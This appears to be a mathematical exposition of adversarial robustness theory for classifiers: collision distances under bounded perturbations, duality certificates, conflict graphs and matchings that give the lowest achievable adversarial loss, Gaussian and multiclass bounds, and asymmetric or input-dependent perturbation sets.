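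The formula also implies that collision distances obey the triangle inequality when f is linear. When f is nonlinear, they can violate it, as an example by Bhagoji and colleagues shows. Their feature is the angle between the horizontal axis and the line from the origin through x, and the attacker has an l2 budget. The collision distance between u = (10, 0) and v = (10, 10) is about 4.5. Shrinking both inputs by a factor of 1,000 does not change their angles, so the collision distance between each input and its shrunken copy is 0. But the two copies are so close to the origin that the collision distance between them is only about 0.0045. The distances from u to v through the copies therefore add up to about 0.0045, far less than the direct distance.

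### The closed form for the l2 norm

For an l2 budget, Bhagoji and colleagues solve the reduced program exactly with the singular value decomposition. This standard factorisation writes L as

L = PΣQᵀ,

where Σ is a diagonal matrix of positive numbers, the singular values, and the columns of P and of Q have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. (Their paper calls the outer matrices U and V, which are easy to confuse with the inputs.) The factor PΣ is injective, so it cancels from both sides of the constraint:

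Qᵀδ = ½Qᵀ(v − u).

One solution is δ = ½QQᵀ(v − u), the perpendicular projection of (v − u)/2 onto the space that the columns of Q span. Every other solution differs from it by a vector perpendicular to that space, and is longer by Pythagoras' theorem. The collision distance is therefore

½‖Qᵀ(v − u)‖₂.

In the example, Q has the single column (1, 2)/√5, so Qᵀ(v − u) = 4/√5 and the distance is 2/√5, as before. The singular values do not appear in the formula, which is consistent with rescaling the features leaving the distance unchanged.

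The formula saves a lot of computation when there are many pairs. A program can compute Q once, replace each input x with Qᵀx, and take half the Euclidean distance between any two results. Two classes of 2,000 images each give 4 million pairs, so this method replaces 4 million convex programs with one factorisation, one matrix multiplication per image, and one distance calculation per pair.

One of the networks that Bhagoji and colleagues tested on MNIST begins with a fully connected layer of 300 units. For this layer, L maps 784 pixels to 300 numbers, so its null space has at least 484 dimensions. If v − u pointed in a uniformly random direction and L had rank 300, Qᵀ(v − u) would be about 62% as long as v − u. For real pairs of digits, the percentage can be higher or lower, depending on which directions the trained layer preserves.

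The l2 formula also applies when B is an ellipsoid. If B is the set of z with ‖Mz‖₂ ≤ 1 for some invertible matrix M, replacing the inputs u and v with Mu and Mv, and L with LM⁻¹, turns the budget into an ordinary l2 budget.

For linear f and any bounded, absorbing B, the collision distance is some norm of the difference between the features of u and v, because u and v appear in the reduced program only in that difference, L(v − u). This holds even when no formula for the norm is available. Bhagoji and colleagues describe the l2 result as essentially the only case where the collision distance simplifies into a distance between features, which is reasonable if they mean a formula as simple as the l2 one.

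With several features and an l∞ or l1 budget, one generally has to solve a linear program. For the 300-unit layer and an l∞ budget, the program has 785 unknowns (the budget and one change per pixel), 300 equations and 1,568 inequalities (two per pixel).

### A certificate that no smaller budget works

Any collision gives an upper bound on the collision distance. For a lower bound, choose a vector y with one weight per feature. If δ satisfies the reduced program with budget ε, then

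y·L(v − u)/2 = y·Lδ = (Lᵀy)·δ ≤ ε‖Lᵀy‖∗.

The final inequality follows from the definition of the dual norm, applied to the weights Lᵀy. If ‖Lᵀy‖∗ is at most 1, the left-hand side is a lower bound on every budget that allows a collision. The dual program looks for the best such bound:

max y·L(v − u)/2 subject to ‖Lᵀy‖∗ ≤ 1.

When B is bounded and absorbing, the largest lower bound equals the collision distance, a property known as strong duality. A solver can therefore return both a perturbation and a vector y. If their values agree, both are optimal, and anyone who can compute the gauge and the dual norm can check this without trusting the solver.

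In the example, y is a single number and the lower bound is 2y. Under the constraint, y can be at most 1/√5 for the l2 norm, 1/3 for the l∞ norm and 1/2 for the l1 norm. The largest lower bounds are therefore 2/√5, 2/3 and 1, which match the distances in the table.

The reduced program belongs to a class of problems that Friedlander, Macêdo and Pong (2013) treat in *Gauge optimization and duality*, namely the minimisation of a gauge over a convex set. One of their examples is the shortest solution of a system of linear equations, which is what δ is here. They also study a second dual that swaps the roles of the objective and the constraint:

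min ‖Lᵀy‖∗ subject to y·L(v − u)/2 ≥ 1.

The value of this program is the reciprocal of the collision distance, provided that the distance is positive. For the l∞ norm in the example, the program minimises 3y subject to 2y ≥ 1. The minimum is 3/2, the reciprocal of the collision distance 2/3.

The vector y also defines a linear classifier on the features, with y as its weights and the score of the midpoint of u and v as its threshold. As a function of the input, this classifier has weights w = Lᵀy, and both u and v lie at distance |w·(v − u)| / (2‖w‖∗) from its boundary. For the best y, that distance equals the collision distance. No classifier on these features can keep both inputs further from its boundary, so for a single pair a linear classifier can be as robust as any other classifier on these features. With more pairs this may no longer hold, since the best y for one pair can be bad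 for another.

### When the minimum exists

Bhagoji and colleagues also rely on the claims that the cone K is closed and that the program attains its minimum because B is closed and the linear equation always has a solution. Both claims hold for every lp ball with p ≥ 1, and more generally for every bounded, absorbing B, but they do not follow from the paper's four conditions on B alone.

If B is bounded, K is closed. Suppose a sequence of members (εᵢ, δᵢ) of K converges to (ε, δ). If ε > 0, the vectors δᵢ/εᵢ lie in B and converge to δ/ε, which is in B because B is closed. If ε = 0, then δᵢ also converges to 0 because B is bounded, so the limit is (0, 0), which is in K. Given any one collision, the solutions whose objective value is no larger form a closed and bounded set, so one of them attains the minimum.

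According to *The Homogenization Cone* (2022), closing the cone of an unbounded set B requires adding, at budget 0, every direction in which a point can travel forever without leaving B. If B is the slab −1 ≤ z₁ ≤ 1, with z₂ unrestricted, these are the vertical directions. Let f be the identity, u = (0, 0) and v = (0, 10). The attacker can move both inputs to (0, 5) with any positive budget but not with a budget of 0, so the infimum is 0 and no budget attains it.

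We can easily repair this gap by requiring the gauge of δ to be at most ε, instead of requiring δ ∈ εB. The two conditions are equivalent for positive budgets, but at budget 0 the gauge condition also allows movement in the free directions. Friedlander and colleagues note that the cone of pairs (δ, ε) satisfying the gauge condition is closed whenever B is closed, convex and contains 0. With this change, the minimum exists under the four conditions whenever some budget allows a collision. Without it, the minimum fails to exist only in cases like the slab, where the infimum is 0.

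A collision may be impossible at any budget. The equation Lδ = L(v − u)/2 always has the solution (v − u)/2, but the attacker also needs some multiple of B to contain a solution. For example, let B be the segment −1 ≤ z₁ ≤ 1 with z₂ = 0, with f still the identity and the inputs still (0, 0) and (0, 10). The attacker can't change the second coordinate, like the loan applicant's date of birth, so the collision distance is infinite.

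The same attacker can make the same inputs collide under some other features. With L = (1, 2), the features are 0 and 20, and the attacker can bring both to 10 by adding 10 to the first coordinate of u and subtracting 10 from the first coordinate of v. Similarly, if a bank fixes an applicant's date of birth but scores a weighted sum of age and income, the applicant can offset their true age with a false income. A collision is possible for every L and every pair of inputs if B is absorbing; otherwise, some pairs can never collide when L is the identity.

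A closely related problem arises in robotics, where engineers measure how near two objects are to touching by computing the smallest factor by which both must grow about their centres before they intersect. *A Ray Intersection Algorithm for Fast Growth Distance Computation Between Convex Sets* (2026) notes that this problem may have no solution for general closed convex sets, but is well defined if both sets are closed and bounded and at least one has an interior. One is enough because that object eventually grows large enough to reach the other's centre. *Differentiable Collision Detection for a Set of Convex Primitives* (2022) poses the problem as a convex program and explains that a solution always exists for its shapes because each one, scaled up far enough, fills all of space.

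The two objects may have different shapes, so we can't merge their movements into one the way Bhagoji and colleagues merge the two perturbations, but the problem is still a convex program. Collisions between linear features can also be computed efficiently without symmetry, because the program with two perturbations is convex whether or not the set B is symmetric. For 784 pixels, symmetry reduces the number of unknowns from 1,569 to 785. If a solver's running time grows with the cube of that number, the reduced program is about eight times faster to solve, but symmetry doesn't affect whether the running time is polynomial.

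If B is not convex, a local minimum may not be global. Even when B is convex, a solver needs a usable description of the set, so Bhagoji and colleagues limit their methods to sets "over which efficient optimization is possible".

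## What collision distances say about the best possible classifier

The collision distance for each pair of inputs in a dataset determines whether that pair can collide at a given budget. From the list of pairs that can collide, we can calculate the lowest error rate that any classifier, whatever its size and training, could achieve against the attacker.

### Why a collision costs accuracy

Let h be a soft classifier, which gives each class a probability and then draws the label at random with those probabilities. A hard classifier is the special case in which every probability is 0 or 1. For an example v with input x and correct label y, let q_v be the lowest probability of the correct label that the attacker can bring about:

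q_v = inf {h(x̃)_y : x̃ ∈ N(x)}.

Suppose the attacker can move both u, of class A, and v, of class B, to the same point x̃. Then q_u is at most the probability of A at x̃, and q_v is at most the probability of B there. These two probabilities sum to at most 1, so

q_u + q_v ≤ 1.

A classifier that is always right about u is therefore always wrong about v. Another classifier could be right half the time about each. The same inequality holds for two inputs whose features can collide, if the classifier sees only the features.

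For two classes, these inequalities are the only restrictions, as Bhagoji and colleagues proved in 2021. We can therefore search over one number per example instead of over all possible classifiers. Given any numbers q_v between 0 and 1 that satisfy the inequality for every colliding pair, we can build a classifier that achieves at least those values. At each point x̃, it gives class A the largest q_u among the class-A examples that the attacker can move there, and gives class B the remaining probability. Every class-A example u then gets at least q_u. A class-B example v gets 1 minus the q_u of some class-A example that can collide with it, which is at least q_v by the inequality.

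### The conflict graph and the least 0-1 loss

The conflict graph has one vertex for each labelled example and an edge between any two examples of different classes that can collide. For linear features, the reduced program from the previous section determines the edges. With two classes, the graph is bipartite, meaning every edge runs from one class to the other.

The 0-1 loss is the probability of a wrong label after the attack. We find its smallest value by solving a linear program that maximises the average of the q_v subject to the inequalities. For a bipartite graph, some optimal solution has only 0s and 1s, so hard classifiers can do as well as soft ones. The best hard classifier correctly labels a set of examples in which no two can collide, even under attack, but the attack can make it mislabel the rest.

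A matching is a set of edges that share no vertices. Any classifier makes at least one error on each edge of a matching, and these errors fall on different examples, so a matching with M edges forces at least M errors. If the graph is bipartite and the matching is the largest possible, M errors are also enough, by the König–Egerváry theorem. The least loss on n equally likely examples is then M/n.

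Suppose four points lie on a line, with class A at 0 and 5 and class B at 3 and 9. If the classifier sees the points themselves, the collision distance of each pair is half the gap between its two points.

| Budget ε | Pairs that can collide | Largest matching | Least loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 | none | 0 | 0 |
| from 1 to below 1.5 | 5–3 | 1 | 1/4 |
| from 1.5 to below 2 | 5–3, 0–3 | 1 | 1/4 |
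| from 2 to below 4.5 | 5–3, 0–3, 5–9 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 4.5 or more | all four pairs | 2 | 1/2 |

At ε = 1.6, both collisions involve the point at 3. A classifier that answers A below 7 and B above it gets that point wrong and the other three right, so its loss is 1/4. At ε = 2, the pairs 0–3 and 5–9 share no point, so every classifier makes at least two errors. Pairing the closest points first would find only one pair, because it would match 3 with 5 and leave 0 and 9, which are too far apart to collide. Standard algorithms find the largest matching in polynomial time.

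### The same result as optimal transport

In 2019, Bhagoji and colleagues proved a version that also covers continuous distributions. Optimal transport is the problem of pairing up the mass of two distributions as cheaply as possible, given a cost for each pair of points. Let the cost be 0 if two inputs can collide and 1 if they can't, and let T be the lowest average cost of pairing one class with the other. If the classes are equally likely, then

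T = 1 − 2 × (least loss).

In the example at ε = 1.6, the best pairing has one pair that can collide and one that can't, so T = 1/2 and the lowest possible loss is 1/4. At ε = 2, T = 0, so no classifier beats random guessing.

The theorem requires each neighbourhood to be nonempty and closed, and to vary with x in a suitably continuous way. It doesn't require convexity or symmetry. Those properties of B help us decide which pairs can collide, and the matching step works the same way for any list of collisions.

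Bhagoji and colleagues also let the attacker's output belong to a different space from the inputs. We can therefore replace N(x) with the set of features the attacker can produce from x. This extends the theorem to classifiers that use a fixed feature extractor, if the extractor is continuous and B is bounded. When the features come from the early layers of a trained network, the theorem bounds the performance of any layers that could follow.

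### Cross-entropy

Developers rarely train on the 0-1 loss, because it gives no gradient to follow. They usually minimise the cross-entropy, which is −log of the probability that the model gives the correct class. The 2021 paper by Bhagoji and colleagues keeps the same inequalities and changes only the objective:

min Σ −p_v log q_v subject to q_u + q_v ≤ 1 for every edge, and 0 ≤ q_v ≤ 1,

where p_v is the probability of example v. This is a convex program. Its minimum value had already appeared in information theory, where Körner introduced it in 1973 as the entropy of a graph.

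Cross-entropy changes which classifier is best. In the four-point example at ε = 1.6, giving up on the point at 3 would make the loss infinite. The algorithm in the 2021 paper finds the best compromise by repeated splitting:

1. It guesses that all examples of a class should have the same probability, equal to the share of that class in the data. Here the guess is 1/2 for everything.
2. A linear program looks for a set of non-colliding examples that disproves the guess. The set {0, 5, 9} does so.
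3. The algorithm splits the data into {0, 5, 3} and {9} and starts again on each part. In the first part, class A makes up two thirds of the examples, so 0 and 5 get probability 2/3 and 3 gets 1/3. The point at 9 gets probability 1.

No further split improves the result, and the minimum cross-entropy is about 0.477 (natural logarithms). At ε = 2 every probability is 1/2, and the loss is log 2 ≈ 0.693, the same as guessing. On image data, this algorithm ran up to 3,000 times faster than a general convex solver.

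### The Gaussian theorem

For Gaussian data there is an explicit answer. Suppose that the two classes are equally likely and follow Gaussian distributions with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ. Let B be closed, convex, absorbing and origin-symmetric. Then Bhagoji and colleagues prove that the least 0-1 loss is Q(α), where Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t, and

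α = min ‖y‖_Σ subject to y + z = μ and z ∈ εB.

The attacker uses z to cancel as much of the mean as the budget allows, and y is what remains. The length ‖y‖_Σ = √(yᵀΣ⁻¹y) measures y relative to the spread of the data.

One half of the proof uses the attack from the previous section, which shifts the first class by −z and the second by z. The classes become Gaussians with means y and −y, and no classifier has an error below Q(‖y‖_Σ) on these.

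The other half is a linear classifier that achieves this error. Let w = Σ⁻¹y and assign the label by the sign of w·x. The attacker can push w·x in the wrong direction by at most ε‖w‖∗, so the error rate on either class is

Q((w·μ − ε‖w‖∗) / √(wᵀΣw)).

The point of εB nearest to μ in the length ‖·‖_Σ is z. Since εB is convex, it lies on one side of the hyperplane through z with normal w. No other point of εB has a larger dot product with w, so w·z = ε‖w‖∗. The numerator is then w·(μ − z) = w·y = α², and the denominator is α. The error is exactly Q(α), so no nonlinear classifier can do better.

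Now take μ = (2, 0.5), Σ equal to the identity matrix, and an l∞ budget. The best z cancels each coordinate of the mean separately, up to the budget, so zᵢ = min(μᵢ, ε). Because Σ is the identity, the best weights w equal y.

| Budget ε | Cancelled part z | Remainder y | Least loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (2, 0.5) | 0.020 |
| 0.25 | (0.25, 0.25) | (1.75, 0.25) | 0.039 |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | (1.5, 0) | 0.067 |
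| 1 | (1, 0.5) | (1, 0) | 0.159 |
| 2 | (2, 0.5) | (0, 0) | 0.5 |

At ε = 1, the lowest possible loss has risen from about 0.02 to 0.16, and the best classifier ignores the second feature. That feature carries information about the class, but an attacker can erase all of it once ε reaches 0.5. A classifier that keeps the original weights (2, 0.5) has a loss of about 0.198 at ε = 1. Dropping the second feature reduces this to 0.159, but raises the loss without an attack from 0.0196 to 0.0228. In this example, there is a trade-off between robustness and ordinary accuracy even for the best possible classifiers.

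The trade-off comes from a mismatch between the attacker's norm and the norm that describes the data. With an l2 budget in the same example, z points in the same direction as μ, so y does too. The weights (2, 0.5) are then best for every budget below the length of μ. For cross-entropy, the 2021 paper proves that the same attack is optimal and that the best probabilities depend on x through the same linear score.

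Models can learn to approach this limit. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies simplified transformers that are given a few labelled examples of a new task in their input. Those that minimise the adversarial training loss approach the lowest possible robust error on each task. They need on the order of √d examples to get within a fixed distance of that error, whereas one is enough without an attacker.

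### The first measurements on images

In 2019, Bhagoji and colleagues calculated the lowest possible loss for three pairs of image classes: the digits 3 and 7 from MNIST, dresses and sneakers from Fashion-MNIST, and cats and horses from CIFAR-10. They used 2,000 training images per class and an l2 budget, drew an edge wherever two images were at most 2ε apart, and computed the best matching. For comparison, they trained networks on attacked images and then attacked those networks on the same data.

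Training no longer converged at budgets above 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10, although the bound still allowed a much better result. The trained classifiers also fell short of the bound at smaller budgets, and the true gap may have been larger than measured, since a stronger attack could have found more errors. For l∞ budgets, the minimum possible loss was nearly always 0 until ε reached 0.5, when it jumped to 1/2 because the attacker can then turn any image into uniform mid-grey.

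The 2021 experiments used 5,000 training images per class. The lowest achievable cross-entropy stayed at 0 up to a perturbation budget of about 3 on MNIST and 4 on CIFAR-10. So the 2019 CIFAR-10 networks failed to train at budgets where a perfectly robust classifier of their training images existed.

For cross-entropy, the gap between the trained networks' loss and the theoretical minimum was fairly small on the two simpler datasets. On Fashion-MNIST with a budget of 5, a standard network reached a training loss of 0.451, against a minimum of 0.401. Training it on the optimal probabilities instead of hard labels, with a lower limit on the probability of the correct class, reduced the loss to 0.419. A larger network's measured loss was 0.387, below the theoretical minimum, probably because the attack missed some successful perturbations. The gap was much larger for the 0-1 loss, so the choice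 of training loss explains part of the problem, but not all of it, because a gap remained for cross-entropy too.

Generalisation was a further difficulty on CIFAR-10. With a budget of 1, the training loss fell to 0, but robust accuracy on new images in this two-class task was only just above 50%.

### Three inputs can need a larger budget than any two of them

The midpoint argument covers only pairs of inputs. With three classes, an attacker may be able to move three inputs to the same point, where the probabilities the classifier assigns to the three correct classes sum to at most 1.

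If three inputs from three different classes are all at l2 distance 1 from one another, a budget of 0.5 is enough to move any two of them to their midpoint. The three midpoints differ, so moving all three inputs to the same point takes a larger budget. The best common point is the centre of the triangle, which is 1/√3 ≈ 0.577 from each corner.

For budgets from 0.5 up to 1/√3, only the pairwise inequalities apply. Adding them gives q_u + q_v + q_w ≤ 3/2, so the average is at most 1/2 and the least loss is 1/2. A soft classifier achieves this loss by assigning probability 1/2 to each of the two classes at any point that two of the inputs can reach. Once the budget reaches 1/√3, the sum is at most 1 and the least loss rises to 2/3.

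A hard classifier already has a loss of 2/3 at a budget of 0.5, because it can classify only one of the three inputs correctly. Randomising can therefore help when there are more than two classes, though it never helps with two.

*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification…* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) also analyses this example for unequal probabilities. If one of the three inputs has probability 1/2 or more, the three-way collision makes no difference, because always answering with that input's class is already optimal. If the inputs form a right-angled or obtuse triangle, all three can collide as soon as the two furthest apart can, because the midpoint of the longest side is at least as close to the third corner as to the other two.

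With an l∞ budget and a classifier that sees the full input, several neighbourhoods share a point whenever every two of them overlap, so checking pairs for collisions is enough. Each neighbourhood is a box, so it allows an interval of values for each coordinate. If every two boxes overlap, then so do every two intervals in each coordinate. The largest left endpoint is therefore no greater than the smallest right endpoint, and all the intervals share a value. Choosing such a value for each coordinate gives a point that lies in every box.

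This shortcut can fail when a linear feature extractor comes first. Let the features be x₁ + x₃ and x₂ + x₃, and take the inputs (0, 0, 0), (2, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 0), whose features are (0, 0), (2, 0) and (2, 2). With an l∞ budget of 1/2, the attacker can change each feature, and the difference between the two features, by at most 1. Any two of the inputs can collide with this budget, but all three cannot, because both features and their difference would have to equal 1. The smallest budget for a three-way collision is 2/3.

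We can still find that budget with a convex program that minimises ε subject to every perturbation lying in εB and all the perturbed inputs having the same features. But symmetry no longer reduces the problem to a single perturbation. In the equilateral triangle, the three best perturbations point 120 degrees apart.

### The conflict hypergraph

To handle many classes, Dai and colleagues replace the conflict graph with a hypergraph, in which an edge can join any number of vertices. An edge joins each group of examples from different classes that can all collide at one point, and the correct-class probabilities in each edge must sum to at most 1. Maximising the average correct-class probability under these constraints is again a linear program, and its solution gives the exact minimum loss for soft classifiers.

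In *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification*, García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2022) derive the same loss using a form of optimal transport that couples all K classes at once. They prove that an attacker can always find an optimal strategy by considering groups of at most K examples.

Other losses change the objective but not the collision constraints. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) shows that minimizing a logarithmic objective under these constraints gives the lowest possible cross-entropy. For the equilateral triangle, this minimum is log 2 ≈ 0.69 when only pairs can collide and log 3 ≈ 1.10 when all three can collide at once.

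The linear program can be enormous, since ten classes of 5,000 images give about 10^37 groups that might form an edge. Dai and colleagues therefore leave out the larger edges. This still gives a valid lower bound, because removing constraints can't raise the minimum loss. For CIFAR-10 with an l2 budget of 4, the calculation took about three minutes with pairs alone and nearly three hours with triples. With groups of four, it didn't finish within a day.

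The larger edges made little difference to the bound. At a budget of 3, the CIFAR-10 hypergraph had 3 million triples and 10 million groups of four, and none of them changed it. In problems with three classes, triples mattered only once the loss exceeded about 0.4. At moderate budgets, most of the useful information is therefore in the pairwise collision distances, which are also the easiest to compute.

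Finding the best hard classifier requires finding the heaviest set of examples in which no two can collide, which is NP-hard for general graphs. The problem remains NP-hard even when the neighbourhoods are convex and symmetric. If every example has its own class, l2 balls in a high enough dimension can produce any conflict graph, because we can slightly lengthen or shorten each side of a regular simplex independently. The difficulty comes from requiring definite labels for more than two classes, and it disappears if the classifier may randomise.

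### How much of the gap remains

The gap between trained models and the bound grew with the number of classes. On a CIFAR-10 task with planes, birds and ships, Dai and colleagues could not get a robust network's training loss much below 0.6, where random guessing gives 0.67, at a budget for which the lowest possible loss was close to 0. Larger networks helped only at the smallest budget tested.

Later models are better, but the gap is still wide. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analyses the models on the RobustBench leaderboard, where the most robust CIFAR-10 model classifies 75.28% of test images correctly under an l∞ budget of 8/255. Because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, every perturbation within that budget has an l2 norm of at most 1.74. Dai and colleagues found a least loss of 0 for the CIFAR-10 training images at an l2 budget of 2, so the least loss for the l∞ budget is also 0. Collisions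 between the training images therefore do not explain the best model's error of nearly 25%.

That comparison sets test accuracy against a bound for the training set, which can be too optimistic for new images. In high dimensions, sampled points can be far apart even when the distributions they come from overlap. The 2021 paper shows this with 100-dimensional Gaussians. The least loss on a sample was still 0 at budgets where the true least loss was positive. In a three-digit MNIST task at a budget of 3, Dai and colleagues found a least loss of 0.088 with 1,000 images per digit and 0.110 with the whole training set.

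The least loss can also be sensitive to tiny changes in the data. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (Kim and Kwon, 2026) gives an example in which three inputs can all meet at a single point under an l1 budget of 1. Moving one input away by an arbitrarily small distance separates it from the other two, which can still collide. If the three inputs are equally likely, the least loss drops from 2/3 to 1/3.

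Another possible explanation for the gap is that the models are too simple. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, contrast earlier results about simple model classes with their own result about unrestricted two-class classifiers. They prove that, for an attacker with budget ε in any norm, the distance between the decision boundaries of the best robust classifier and the best ordinary classifier is at most of order ε when the ordinary boundary is regular enough, and of order √ε otherwise. For small budgets, robustness therefore requires only a small shift of the boundary, provided that the model can represent the shifted boundary and training can find it.

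## Convex neighbourhoods that are not symmetric or not the same everywhere

So far, the attacker could change an input as far in any direction as in the opposite one, and had the same options around every input. Many attacks outside image classification don't fit these assumptions. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* that removing a digital signature from malware is easier than adding one signed by Microsoft. Malware authors also tend to add harmless-looking code instead of deleting code, because deleting it might break the program. Even in images, a black pixel can get brighter but not darker.

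If the neighbourhoods are convex and the features are linear, we can still find the smallest collision by convex optimisation, but we can no longer simplify the problem to a search for a single perturbation.

### The difference body

Suppose first that B is convex, closed and bounded, but not symmetric. The program with two perturbations is still convex, but the averaging step fails because −δ′ may lie outside εB.

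The features constrain only the difference δ − δ′. As δ and δ′ range over εB, their difference ranges over ε(B − B), where

B − B = {a − b : a, b ∈ B}.

This set is the difference body of B, which Bianchini, in *A sharp Rogers & Shephard type inequality for the p-difference body*, describes as the sum of a convex body and its reflection through the origin. The collision distance is therefore

min {‖v − u + n‖_{B−B} : Ln = 0},

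where the subscript marks the gauge of B − B. For injective features, this is just the gauge of v − u. If B is symmetric, then B − B = 2B, which is where the factor ½ in the earlier formula came from.

Let B = [0, 1] on the number line, so that the attacker can only increase inputs, and let u = 0 and v = 3. The difference body is [−1, 1] and the collision distance is 3, because v cannot decrease and u must therefore increase by 3. With B = [−1, 1] the distance would be 1.5. The program with one perturbation would wrongly return 1.5 for B = [0, 1] too, because it allows v to decrease. With u and v swapped, it would find no collision.

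The difference body is symmetric even when B is not, so the collision distance doesn't depend on the order of the two inputs. For example, when B is the triangle with corners (2, −1), (−1, 2) and (−1, −1), the change (2, −1) needs a smaller budget than its reverse, (−2, 1). The difference body is the hexagon where |w₁|, |w₂| and |w₁ + w₂| are all at most 3, so two inputs that differ by (2, −1) have a collision distance of 2/3 in either order.

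B gives every pair of inputs the same collision distance as the symmetric set S = ½(B − B), because S − S = B − B. With two classes, the least loss depends only on which pairs can collide, so it is the same whether the attacker uses B or S. For B = [0, 1], S is [−½, ½], which is the same interval moved to the left. Moving B doesn't change any collision distance, because it moves both perturbed inputs by the same amount.

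The triangle is not a shifted copy of a symmetric set, and its S has 1.5 times its area. No convex set in the plane has a larger ratio. The Rogers–Shephard inequality bounds the volume of B − B in d dimensions by (2d choose d) times the volume of B. Only simplices, the higher-dimensional counterparts of triangles, reach this bound. *On unbalanced difference bodies and Godbersen's conjecture* (2024) derives the fact that only simplices reach it from a characterisation of the simplex.

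With three classes, B and S are no longer interchangeable. For example, any two of the inputs (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 3) can collide with budget 1 under either the triangle or its S. Bringing all three to a common point takes a budget of 2 under the triangle, but only 4/3 under S.

For a single feature with weights w, the collision distance is

|w·(v − u)| / (max_B w·z − min_B w·z).

The denominator is the width of B in the direction of w, which equals 2‖w‖∗ when B is symmetric. For the triangle and w = (3, 4), it is 5 + 7 = 12.

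### Why nobody needs to compute B − B

The difference body is useful for understanding the problem, but writing down all its inequalities can be infeasible. A simplex in n dimensions has n + 1 facets (flat sides), each of which corresponds to one linear inequality. Ardila, Beck and colleagues proved in *Root polytopes and growth series of root lattices* (2008) that its difference body has 2^(n+1) − 2 facets. For a simplex in the 784 dimensions of an MNIST digit, the number of inequalities grows from 785 to more than 10^236. In general, listing the facets of a sum of two polytopes is NP-hard, according to *Polyhedral Control Design* (2024).

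The program with two perturbations avoids the problem by requiring δ and δ′ to lie in εB separately. This takes 2 × 785 = 1,570 inequalities and 784 more unknowns. The huge number of facets appears only if we eliminate the extra unknowns.

A second way around the problem uses the support function of a set, which gives the largest value of λ·z over all z in the set for each direction λ. The support function of B − B at λ is the support function of B at λ plus its value at −λ. Any procedure that maximises linear functions over B can therefore be called twice, at λ and at −λ, to find the maximum of λ·z over B − B.

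*A Ray Intersection Algorithm for Fast Growth Distance Computation Between Convex Sets* uses this fact for the robotics problem of growing two objects until they touch. The collision distance is a special case of that problem when B has 0 in its interior and the features are injective. A ray from 0 towards v − u leaves the difference body at the point β(v − u), and the collision distance is 1/β. The algorithm keeps one polytope inside the difference body and another around it, and refines both near the point where the ray leaves. The inner polytope gives an upper bound on the distance and the outer one a lower bound, so the gap between them limits the error at every stage. For shapes in two and three dimensions, the computation takes about a microsecond.

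### Shapes that depend on the input

If each input x has its own convex set B_x, its neighbourhood is N(x) = x + εB_x. The neighbourhoods of u and v collide when u + δ = v + δ′ for some δ in εB_u and δ′ in εB_v, which is the same as v − u being in ε(B_u − B_v). The conditions on δ and δ′ are both convex, so the program is too.

Relative error is a simple example. Suppose the attacker can change a positive number x to anything between x(1 − ε) and x(1 + ε). The intervals around u = 1 and v = 3 first touch when 1 + ε = 3(1 − ε), which gives ε = ½ and a meeting point of 1.5. Reaching the midpoint, 2, from u would require ε = 1.

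Symmetry alone does not guarantee the midpoint rule. B_u and B_v are both symmetric here, but the averaging step takes the midpoint of δ and −δ′, which now belong to sets of different sizes. For relative error, the collision distance of two positive numbers is |v − u|/(u + v), so two large numbers are easier to confuse than two small numbers with the same gap.

The neighbourhood may also depend on the class. In malware detection, only the malware moves, because people who write ordinary software have no reason to disguise it. If u is malware and v is benign, B_v contains only 0, and the collision distance is the budget needed to give u the features of v. This distance does depend on direction. If the attacker's set is [0, 1], malware at 0 can imitate a benign program at 3 with a budget of 3, but malware at 3 can never imitate a benign program at 0.

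### Valid ranges

Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so a realistic neighbourhood of an image x is the part of x + εB inside the box R of valid images. For most images, this neighbourhood is asymmetric even when B is an ordinary ball. In an MNIST digit, for instance, most pixels are exactly 0 and can only increase.

If B is symmetric and the features are injective, requiring perturbed images to stay in the valid range R does not change the best attack. Without this requirement, the best attack moves both inputs to their midpoint, and the midpoint of two valid images is valid because R is convex.

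For features that discard information, the best attack usually moves the two inputs to different points, which can fall outside the allowed range. For example, let L = (1, 2), u = (0, 0) and v = (1, 0), with an l∞ budget and both coordinates restricted to [0, 1], so that the features of u and v are 0 and 1.

| Calculation | u moves to | v moves to | Shared feature | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
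| Range ignored | (1/6, 1/6) | (5/6, −1/6) | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Range enforced | (1/4, 1/4) | (3/4, 0) | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Range enforced and δ′ = −δ | (1/2, 0) | (1/2, 0) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The first attack requires a negative pixel value. If pixel values must stay within the allowed range, a budget of ε can raise the feature of u by 3ε, using both coordinates, but can lower the feature of v by only ε, because v's second coordinate is already 0. The features meet when 3ε = 1 − ε, so the collision distance is 1/4, and the shared feature is no longer the feature of the midpoint.

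If we require opposite perturbations (δ′ = −δ), the second coordinate cannot help, because any increase for u would require a decrease for v, which would take v out of range. The error can be much larger than in this example. With L = (1, 100), the true distance is 1/102, but requiring opposite perturbations still gives 1/2.

The two-perturbation program with the constraints u + δ ∈ R and v + δ′ ∈ R gives the correct collision distance and is still convex. Ignoring the range R can only make the distance too small, since it gives the attacker extra options, while forcing the two perturbations to be opposite can only make it too large.

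The neighbourhoods x + εB in the analysis by Bhagoji and colleagues are not restricted to the pixel range. Their l2 formula for a linear layer is therefore exact if the attacker can leave that range, but may underestimate the distance if the attacker must stay within it. Some edges in the resulting conflict graph could then represent collisions that no pair of valid images can produce, which could make the minimum loss calculated from the graph too high. The bounds for classifiers that see the whole image don't have this problem, because those collisions happen at midpoints, which are also within the pixel range.

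### Budgets that do more than scale a set

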